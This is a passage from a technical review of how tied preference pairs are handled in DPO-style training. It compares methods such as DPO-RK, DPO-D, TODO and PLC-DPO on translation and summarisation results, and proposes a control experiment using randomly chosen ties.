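For the first translation task, Chinese to English, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, on older translation data, then sampled 32 translations of each sentence from it. They scored every translation with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with one by a human. For each sentence, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the most similar scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A French–English task used the same procedure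 and gave about 800 pairs of each kind.

With 32 translations per sentence, there are 496 possible pairs, so the closest two usually have almost identical BLEURT scores. But they may not be equally good, because BLEURT has known flaws, such as failing to penalise some long, repetitive translations.

For summarization, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. Because the dataset doesn't mark ties, they first trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each post as tied. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data.

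These pairs are less clearly ties than the translation pairs, because the closest pair for a post isn't necessarily close and people had named a winner in every one. To check the method, Chen and colleagues reversed the winners of all the tied pairs and retrained ordinary DPO. The retrained model's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% with the original labels. With 256 test summaries, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the human labels on these pairs seem to have contained little useful information.

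Neither method has a judge compare two answers in both orders. The translation ties come from scoring one translation at a time, so position can't affect them, and the answers in every tied pair are close by some measure. A judge with a strong position bias would produce a very different set of ties.

### Ties and quality

Chen and colleagues trained models with ordinary DPO, first on the clear pairs alone and then, in separate runs, on the clear and tied pairs together. They trained models with DPO-RK and DPO-D on the combined pairs. For each method, they tried a range of β values and measured output quality and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for text that the trained model writes, and it is zero if training changed nothing.

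The table shows each method's best score and, in brackets, the lowest divergence at which it reached that score. Translation is scored with BLEURT. Summarization scores are the percentage of summaries that beat a human-written one according to PairRM, a model trained to compare answers.

| Training | Chinese–English | French–English | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5 |
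| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5 (57.1) |
| DPO, with ties | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5 (70.7) |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0 (12.5) |
| DPO-D, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5 (54.1) |

One Chinese–English run of ordinary DPO reached 67.7, but the table leaves it out because the run's translations were about three times as long as the human ones.

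On Chinese–English, adding tied pairs lowered ordinary DPO's score by half a point, while both tie-aware methods matched the best score from clear pairs, 67.1, at less than half the divergence. However, Chen and colleagues did not test ordinary DPO on clear pairs at a divergence below 29. Its score was still steady at the highest β they tried, so it might also have reached 67.1 at a lower divergence. Where the methods' divergences overlap, between about 28 and 50, no method consistently scores highest.

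Summarization provides better evidence, because the methods can be compared at similar divergences. At a divergence of about 10, ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% of comparisons and DPO-D won 67.2%. At about 6, ordinary DPO won 59.0% and DPO-RK won 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neither difference is conclusive alone, but the tie-aware methods lead throughout this range. The advantage disappears at the highest win rates, where DPO-D needed almost as much divergence as ordinary DPO to reach 71.5% and DPO-RK never reached that rate.

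The French–English scores are nearly identical for all four methods, but ordinary DPO does better on other measures. At its best BLEURT score, DPO-RK wrote translations 20% longer than the human ones and scored 31.4 on BLEU, an older metric based on matching words and phrases. Ordinary DPO with ties reached 39.1, the highest BLEU score of any run, with translations of about the right length. The experiment is small, with only 800 ties, but it shows that a low divergence doesn't guarantee good output.

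The claim that ties hurt DPO but not the variants therefore holds fairly well for Chinese–English and summarization, but not for French–English. Chen and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so we don't know how much of the differences is due to chance.

### Can the trained models recognise a tie?

A tie-aware model can classify a new pair by choosing the most probable of three outcomes: A wins, B wins or a tie. At ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie if the margin is between −0.85 and 0.85. The Davidson rule at ν = 1 predicts a tie over a wider range, from −1.39 to 1.39.

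Chen and colleagues applied both rules to 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied Chinese–English pairs kept out of training. Labelling every pair a tie would have scored 50%. The table gives the results in per cent at β = 0.1, where every method did best.

| Rule | Training | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1 | 87.1 | 33.1 |
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, with ties | 67.0 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
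| Rao–Kupper | DPO-RK, with ties | 73.1 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 65.3 | 84.4 | 46.3 |
| Davidson | DPO, with ties | 71.0 | 59.1 | 82.8 |
| Davidson | DPO-D, with ties | 73.8 | 79.6 | 67.9 |

The models learned something about ties that carried over to new sentences. Much of the improvement came from adding ties to the data, even with ordinary DPO and an arbitrary winner for each tie. With the Davidson rule, this raised overall accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and switching to DPO-D added another 2.8.

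The margins on the held-out pairs show what changed. The table gives the average margin and its standard deviation, again at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The average margin on tied pairs is close to zero in every row because large positive and negative margins cancel out, so the spread is more informative. A model trained only on clear pairs typically gives a tied pair a margin of about 13 in either direction, which corresponds to near certainty that one translation is better. DPO-RK reduces the spread to 1.3. DPO-D leaves a somewhat larger spread, as its weaker pull toward zero would suggest, but it also keeps larger margins on the clear pairs.

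This overconfidence matters if developers use the trained model to score new answers. It matters less if they only want good translations, since the models trained on clear pairs alone translated just as well.

### Why the choice of ν matters

Chen and colleagues had no large dataset of annotated ties from which to estimate ν, so they kept their default values. They report that these worked well without tuning and suggest that tuning could improve the results.

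Half of the translation pairs in the training data are ties because the researchers made one tied pair for every clear pair. If they had learned ν from this data, its value would have reflected that decision and not how often people see two translations as equal.

The value of ν affects the margin a model learns. In the earlier example of a judge with a pull of 1 and the same error in both orders, the bread pair gets a consistent verdict for A 35% of the time, a consistent verdict for B 20% of the time and a recovered tie 45% of the time. With enough such pairs, DPO-RK would learn a margin of 0.27 at ν = 1.5, 0.43 at ν = 3 and 1.05 at ν = 10, compared with a true gap of 0.4. The default of 3 comes close only because this judge's own tie parameter happens to be about 2.7.

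A higher ν enlarges the margin because it raises the threshold α, which a win must exceed before its loss becomes small. Since β determines how far the model must move to produce a given margin, a developer who changes ν may also have to change β. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing methods at equal divergence instead of equal β.

### TODO and its threshold

*TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) derives the same loss as DPO-RK from the same Rao–Kupper threshold, though Guo and colleagues write the tie parameter as φ. Their experiments use Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B and differ from those of Chen and colleagues in the models, the source of the ties and the size of the threshold.

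Most of their data come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. Two answers tie if their overall scores are equal, which happens in 17.0% of pairs. Some of these tied pairs end up in ordinary DPO training with an arbitrary winner. In one, the question is what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers say she was a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset marks the first as better.

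Guo and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had declared the ties. As in Chen and colleagues' work, none of the ties are flipped verdicts.

They kept each training set at 20,000 pairs, so each added tie replaced a clear pair, whereas Chen and colleagues added ties to an unchanged set of clear pairs. The table shows the percentage of 1,500 held-out, non-tied pairs for which Mistral-7B gave the better answer the higher score.

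| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | diverged | 75.5 | 77.3 | 76.4 |
| TODO, α = 1.2 | diverged | 75.3 | diverged | diverged |

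Guo and colleagues say they used α = 0.5, but the figures in their main comparison of methods match those for α = 0.1. On Arena, adding ties raises accuracy by 1.7 percentage points at α = 0.1 but by only 0.3 at α = 0.5. The standard error of each figure is about 1 point, so all of these differences could be noise.

At thresholds up to 0.5, ties from equal GPT-4 scores slightly lowered accuracy, whereas ties that people declared slightly raised it. Human ties may be more informative, but the drop on UltraFeedback could also come from having 4,000 fewer clear pairs. Ordinary DPO lost a little over 1 point of accuracy on each dataset.

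The threshold of about 1.1 that worked for Chen and colleagues is in the range where TODO became unstable. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.01, a tenth of the lowest value in the translation experiments, and trained for three epochs. They suggest that a large threshold makes the loss on wins very large early in training, when margins are small. A value of ν that works in one setup may therefore fail in another.

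The drawback of a small threshold is that it makes ties improbable. At α = 0.5, two equally good answers tie only 24% of the time, and a win for one of the answers is always at least as probable as a tie. A model trained with this threshold can use ties to adjust its margins, but it would never predict a tie under the three-way rule that Chen and colleagues used.

#### Gains without any ties

TODO also beat DPO in several tests when the training data contained no ties, so part of its advantage must come from the threshold on wins. On Reward Bench, a collection of preference tests, Mistral-7B trained without ties averaged 71.0% with DPO and 73.6% with TODO. Adding ties didn't clearly improve the TODO score, which was 73.7% with 10% ties and 72.5% with 30%.

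Nearly all of this lead comes from one of Reward Bench's five categories, a collection of older preference datasets. TODO scored 5 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO in that category in every comparison. Without that category, TODO and DPO each have the higher average in four of the eight combinations of model and tie rate.

The results on six tests of knowledge and common sense are also hard to attribute to ties. With Mistral-7B, TODO averaged 71.0% without ties and 71.2% with 20% ties, while ordinary DPO, which ties are supposed to harm, rose from 66.2% to 70.8%. Both methods dropped sharply at 30% ties. Swings of that size suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. With Llama 3-8B, both methods scored within 0.7 points of the model before preference training.

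*TODO* therefore supports the claim that a threshold doesn't harm training and may help a little. It is weak evidence that a model gains from the ties themselves.

### Later work

Chen and colleagues' revised paper, published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that the tie-aware variants outperformed DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. The first version reported only that the variants mostly matched DPO at a lower divergence. Another successor, *PLC-DPO* (2026), corrects unreliable preference labels and includes a separate state for ties.

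*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties for a different purpose, to stop a model from relying on superficial features such as length or formatting. DPO can learn to rely on such a feature if preferred answers have it more often, or if it tends to occur with something that does make answers better. Collecting more pairs from the same source fixes neither problem.

The remedy is to add pairs whose answers have the same essential content but differ in the superficial feature, and pick the winner at random. In the bread example, a developer could pair answer A with a copy that has bullet points. Because each version wins half the time, the bullet points do not predict the winner on these pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* credits Moya and colleagues with showing that such ties reduce a model's reliance on superficial features in DPO training.

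This works because the developer knows the two answers have the same content. After a flipped verdict, the developer doesn't know that, and the answers may differ in a way the judge missed.

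## Do recovered ties help or harm training?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The loss formulas show that a false tie, meaning a tie label on a pair with a clear difference in quality, can cancel the effect of many correct labels. The closest experiments used ties that AI judges declared or pairs with equal scores, and they found gains over ordinary DPO. But any tie label keeps a model near its reference model, so the gains may have had nothing to do with how close the answers were in quality. To find out, a developer would have to compare recovered ties with the same number of randomly assigned ones.

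### The cost of a false tie

Suppose answer A is right, answer B is wrong, and a model has already learned a margin of 4 in A's favour. A judge with a strong position bias changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, so the developer records a tie. Under the gradient formulas of Chen and colleagues, with their default values, this false tie pulls the DPO-RK margin towards zero with a strength of 0.94, while a correct win for A would raise it with a strength of only 0.05. Offsetting one false tie therefore takes about 18 correct labels on similar pairs. In DPO-D the strengths are 0.38 and 0.12, so about three correct labels are enough.

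The imbalance arises because a correct win has little effect once the model already prefers A, while a tie weakens that preference. In DPO-RK, a false tie at this margin pushes the margin down almost as strongly as a label that names B the winner (0.99), although the tie's effect stops once the margin reaches zero. A false tie therefore does damage only after the model has learned from other pairs to tell such answers apart.

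The tie parameter ν changes the cost. The table gives the push and pull at a margin of 4.

| Loss | Push from a correct win | Pull from a false tie | Correct wins needed to offset one false tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK, ν = 1.65 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 33 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 3 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 18 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 5 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 11 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 5 |
| DPO-D, ν = 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 3 |
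| DPO-D, ν = 3 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.2 |

The first row corresponds to the threshold of 0.5 that Guo and colleagues tried in *TODO*. A small threshold kept their training stable, but it raises the loss on false ties because the model then assigns almost no probability to ties on lopsided pairs. In DPO-RK, a higher ν helps mainly by strengthening the gradient from wins. In DPO-D, it also weakens the gradient from ties, including correct ones.

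### What a strong position pull does to the margins

A few false ties needn't do much harm, because both tie models give ties some probability even when one answer is much better. Wins for the better answer raise the margin, and ties lower it. If all the other labels on such pairs are wins for the better answer, these effects balance at a margin of 4 when ties make up 5% of the labels in DPO-RK, or 24% in DPO-D. The margin falls below 4 only if ties are more common than that.

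The next table applies this to pairs with a true gap of 4. It assumes that the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, that its pull toward one position is the same for every pair, and that there is enough data for the margins to converge.

| Pull b | Pairs recorded as ties | Margin learned by DPO-RK, ν = 3 | Margin learned by DPO-D, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
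| 2 | 12.1% | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 2.1 | 3.7 |

A pull of 1 reduces each method's margin by about a tenth, and a pull of 3 reduces it by about half. DPO-D therefore isn't much more robust than DPO-RK here, despite the ratio of 3 to 1 in the earlier comparison. That comparison used a margin of 4 for both methods, but DPO-D learns about twice the true gap from this kind of judge. At a margin of 8, one false tie in DPO-D outweighs about 27 correct wins.

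Setting Davidson's ν to match the judge would correct the average. For a judge with a pull of 3, the matching ν is 10.07, and DPO-D would then learn a margin of 8 again. This correction depends on the pull being the same for every pair.

The shrunken margins still favour the better answer, so shrinking them uniformly mostly makes the model learn less from each pair. Flips are a bigger problem when they cluster on one kind of pair. A weak judge may flip on most pairs of long proofs but few pairs of emails. The tie labels would then train the model to keep the reference model's odds between right and wrong proofs, although the developer probably wanted to improve those odds. No single value of ν can correct this, because the value that suits the proofs would be wrong for the emails.

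### Training on ties that AI judges declared

Liu and colleagues come closest to an experiment with a judge's ties. They prompted Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553, out of more than 160,000. These are declared ties, and Liu and colleagues don't mention a swap test.

Such a small number of ties would hardly affect training on the whole dataset, so Liu and colleagues built smaller training sets with varying shares of ties and filled the rest with randomly chosen untied pairs. They trained Pythia-2.8B twice on each set, once with ordinary DPO and once with a Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 5, which they call TDPO. The judge that had not labelled the ties then compared the two models' answers.

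The win rates appear only in a plot. TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties for both labellers, and was well above 50% when the training set contained only ties. With Llama as the labeller and Qwen as the evaluator, TDPO won more than half of the decided comparisons at every tie share above 0.2. With the roles reversed, it did slightly worse.

The result for ties alone, which looks like the best evidence for TDPO, may mean only that an essentially untrained model beats one trained on poor labels. Every margin starts at zero, so if all the labels are ties, TDPO should leave the model unchanged apart from numerical noise. Ordinary DPO has to learn a winner for every pair, presumably the one in the original dataset, even though the judge's verdict was a tie. Dropping the tied pairs would have had the same effect as training on them with TDPO.

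The rising win rate has a similar weakness. As ties replace untied pairs, ordinary DPO trains on more unreliable winners, so TDPO's win rate against it can rise even if TDPO doesn't improve. Comparing both models with a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, would have shown whether TDPO improved or DPO got worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that TDPO did worse with Qwen's labels because Qwen applied a looser standard and produced too many ties. That is plausible, but they changed the labeller and the evaluator together, so the difference could come from either. If the looser standard is the problem, recovered ties should concern a developer more than Qwen's ties, because even Qwen labelled only about 2% of the pairs as ties, whereas a swap test can easily turn 15% to 50% of a dataset into ties.

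Their simulation favours ties more clearly. They invented a reward function, generated labels from the Rao–Kupper model, and trained one reward model with the ties and another with a random winner for each tie. The model trained with the ties estimated the true margins more accurately, by 0.021 on average at ν = 2 and 0.035 at ν = 10. They report only these differences, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is relative to the total error. The simulation also assumes that every tie follows the Rao–Kupper model, which is in doubt for flipped verdicts.

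### Inferring ties during training

*PLC-DPO* describes a method that needs no tie labels. The method uses the model's own reward margin to estimate whether each pair's preference label is correct, reversed or uninformative, and treats uninformative labels as ties. The paper calls a reversed label a "flip", which is unrelated to a flipped verdict.

The method first standardises the margin d by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. The result, z, is high if the model agrees with the label more strongly than usual. Each state then gets a score:

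Correct label: w₁ exp(z/h)
Reversed label: w₂ exp(−z/h)
Tie: w₃ exp(−|z|/k)

The w's are starting weights, and h and k set how quickly the scores change with z. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives weights that add up to 1. The paper calls these weights a "posterior-like" distribution and warns that they aren't calibrated probabilities.

The loss on the pair is a weighted sum of the losses for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. The loss for a correct label is the ordinary DPO loss, −ln σ(d), where d is the margin, and the loss for a reversed label is −ln σ(−d). The tie loss is ln(1 + exp(|d|)), which is lowest at a margin of zero. It equals the ordinary DPO loss for a win by whichever answer the model scores lower. Unlike the tie losses in DPO-RK and DPO-D, it has a gradient with respect to d of magnitude at least one half until the margin reaches zero.

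Training starts with ordinary DPO and later blends in the corrected loss, most strongly on pairs where one state clearly dominates. The tie loss has little influence on pairs with unusually large margins because their tie weight is small. A fixed tie label, by contrast, has the most influence on the pairs that the model separates most clearly.

One weakness is that z measures distance from the average margin, not from zero. Suppose the average margin is 2, with a standard deviation of 2. A pair with a margin of 2 then has z = 0, which gives the highest tie score, while a pair with a margin of 0 has z = −1, which counts as evidence that its label is reversed. If the three starting weights are equal, the tie weight reaches its maximum of one third only at z = 0, where no state dominates and the method falls back on ordinary DPO.

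#### Does the tie state find ties?

The method's developers first checked the tie weights against UltraFeedback's own quality scores. Among held-out pairs, the fifth with the smallest score gaps had higher tie weights and smaller model margins than the fifth with the largest gaps. This is a reasonable check, although the training labels came from the same scores.

They then replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose scores were exactly equal, and retrained models with three methods. RE-PO, the main competing method, can weaken or reverse a label but cannot represent a tie. The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same altered data, averaged over three sets of test prompts.

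| Equal-score pairs in training | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8 | 58.3 |
| 5% | 45.1 | 60.7 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| 30% | 51.6 | 68.5 |

With 30% added ties, PLC-DPO leads RE-PO by about 17 points, but it already led by 11.5 with none. Only the remaining 5 or so could be due to better handling of ties. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the opponent also changes from row to row. Ordinary DPO probably gets worse as ties increase, so the rise from 58.3 to 68.5 doesn't show that PLC-DPO's answers improved.

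The weights suggest that the tie state plays a minor part. The developers applied a model trained on the original data to the set with 30% equal-score pairs. The average tie weight was 0.094 on the equal-score pairs and 0.084 on the rest. A randomly chosen equal-score pair would have a higher tie weight than a randomly chosen pair from the rest about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weight for a reversed label rose much more, from 0.127 to 0.194. A higher reversed-label weight also weakens the label, since giving equal weight to the correct and reversed states counts as half a win for each answer.

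Comparison with human judgments gives a similar result. On MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, the average tie weight (out of 1) was 0.081 where the annotators all agreed, 0.090 where they disagreed, and 0.100 where most of them called a tie. With more than 10,000 pairs, these differences are statistically clear and in the expected order, but they are too small to identify individual ties.

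Removing the tie state from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed state lowered it to 51.6%. The version without ties did slightly worse on all four test sets, but the 1.4-point drop could be chance, because scores on one of these test sets had a standard deviation of 7 points when the developers repeated a training run with three random seeds.

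### Why staying near the reference proves little

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, tie-aware methods scored about as well as ordinary DPO while generally staying closer to the reference model, which suggests another benefit. The pull from a tie label depends only on the current margin and ν, so the same label on a pair with a large quality gap would restrain the model just as strongly. The closeness to the reference model therefore need not come from information in the ties.

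Suppose a developer labels a random half of the pairs in a dataset as ties and the other half as wins for the better answer. The model can't predict which pairs are ties, so the best margin is the same for every pair, about 1.3 in DPO-RK and 2.2 in DPO-D. Without the ties, the margins would keep growing, so the ties would lower the divergence from the reference model even though they contain no information about quality.

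Divergence is easy to lower in other ways too. In the Chinese–English experiment with β = 0.5, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, whose loss isn't tie-aware, cut the divergence from 51 to 15. Raising β to 1.55 instead cut it to 29 without any tied pairs.

Better output at the same divergence would be stronger evidence, but still not conclusive. Models that move too far from the reference can learn to exploit flaws in the quality metric. One of the translation models, for example, wrote translations three times too long. Random ties might prevent some of that by limiting the margins. Chen and colleagues reversed the winners of tied pairs, but this doesn't settle the question because it tested the winner labels, not the choice of pairs.

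### A control with random ties

A developer could test the choice of pairs by training on three versions of the same data. Suppose a swap test on 10,000 pairs gives 7,000 consistent verdicts and 3,000 flips.

| Version | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Flips dropped | the 7,000 consistent pairs | none |
| Recovered ties | the same 7,000 pairs | the 3,000 flipped pairs |
| Random ties | the same 7,000 pairs | 3,000 other pairs, chosen at random |

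The random ties should come from a separate reserve, so that all three versions keep the same wins. Drawing only pairs with consistent verdicts makes the comparison sharper, because a plain random draw would include about 900 pairs on which the judge also flips. At this flip rate, the developer would need a reserve of about 4,300 pairs to find 3,000 consistent ones.

If the model trained on recovered ties writes better answers than the one trained on random ties, the flipped pairs were more suitable as ties than randomly chosen pairs. If both do equally well and beat the model trained without ties, the benefit comes from regularization, and a higher β might provide it with less work. Recovered ties could even do worse than random ones if the judge's flips are concentrated in the pairs the model most needs to learn from.

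The developer should train each version at several values of β, with several random seeds, and have people or a different judge evaluate the answers. When win rates are near 50%, the test needs about 2,200 prompts per model for a difference of 3 percentage points to equal two standard errors, even before counting variation between training runs.

No published study appears to train a language model on flipped verdicts as ties and include such a control. Shibata and Miyamura's essay-grading experiment trained a small scoring network on recovered ties, but compared it with leaving position bias uncorrected. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) uses swap-tested verdicts for DPO to make a small model's writing sound less machine-made. It keeps the 307 of 382 pairs on which the judge was consistent and drops the other 75. The first model trained this way, on 89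 pairs, beat its starting point in 18 of 24 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. A developer can evidently make progress without the flipped pairs, but the experiment doesn't test whether adding them as ties would have helped.

*Selective Tie Learning* examines whether the choice of ties matters, using a simple log-linear model in which the effect of each tie can be calculated. Some ties increased the model's reliance on misleading features instead of reducing it. The paper's theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of the ties. So the choice among known ties can matter, but the test doesn't compare ties with randomly chosen pairs, and its results may not carry over to large language models.

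Correct ties may also add little. *RENEW* (2026) trains world models, which predict how a simulated environment will change, on comparisons between pairs of predictions. Two predictions tie only when their errors are exactly equal, so there are no false ties. The paper compares dropping tied pairs with giving each prediction half a win, using two training methods in three environments. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, including ties lowered the simpler method's final error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in both cases, and the effects in the other two environments were small and inconsistent.
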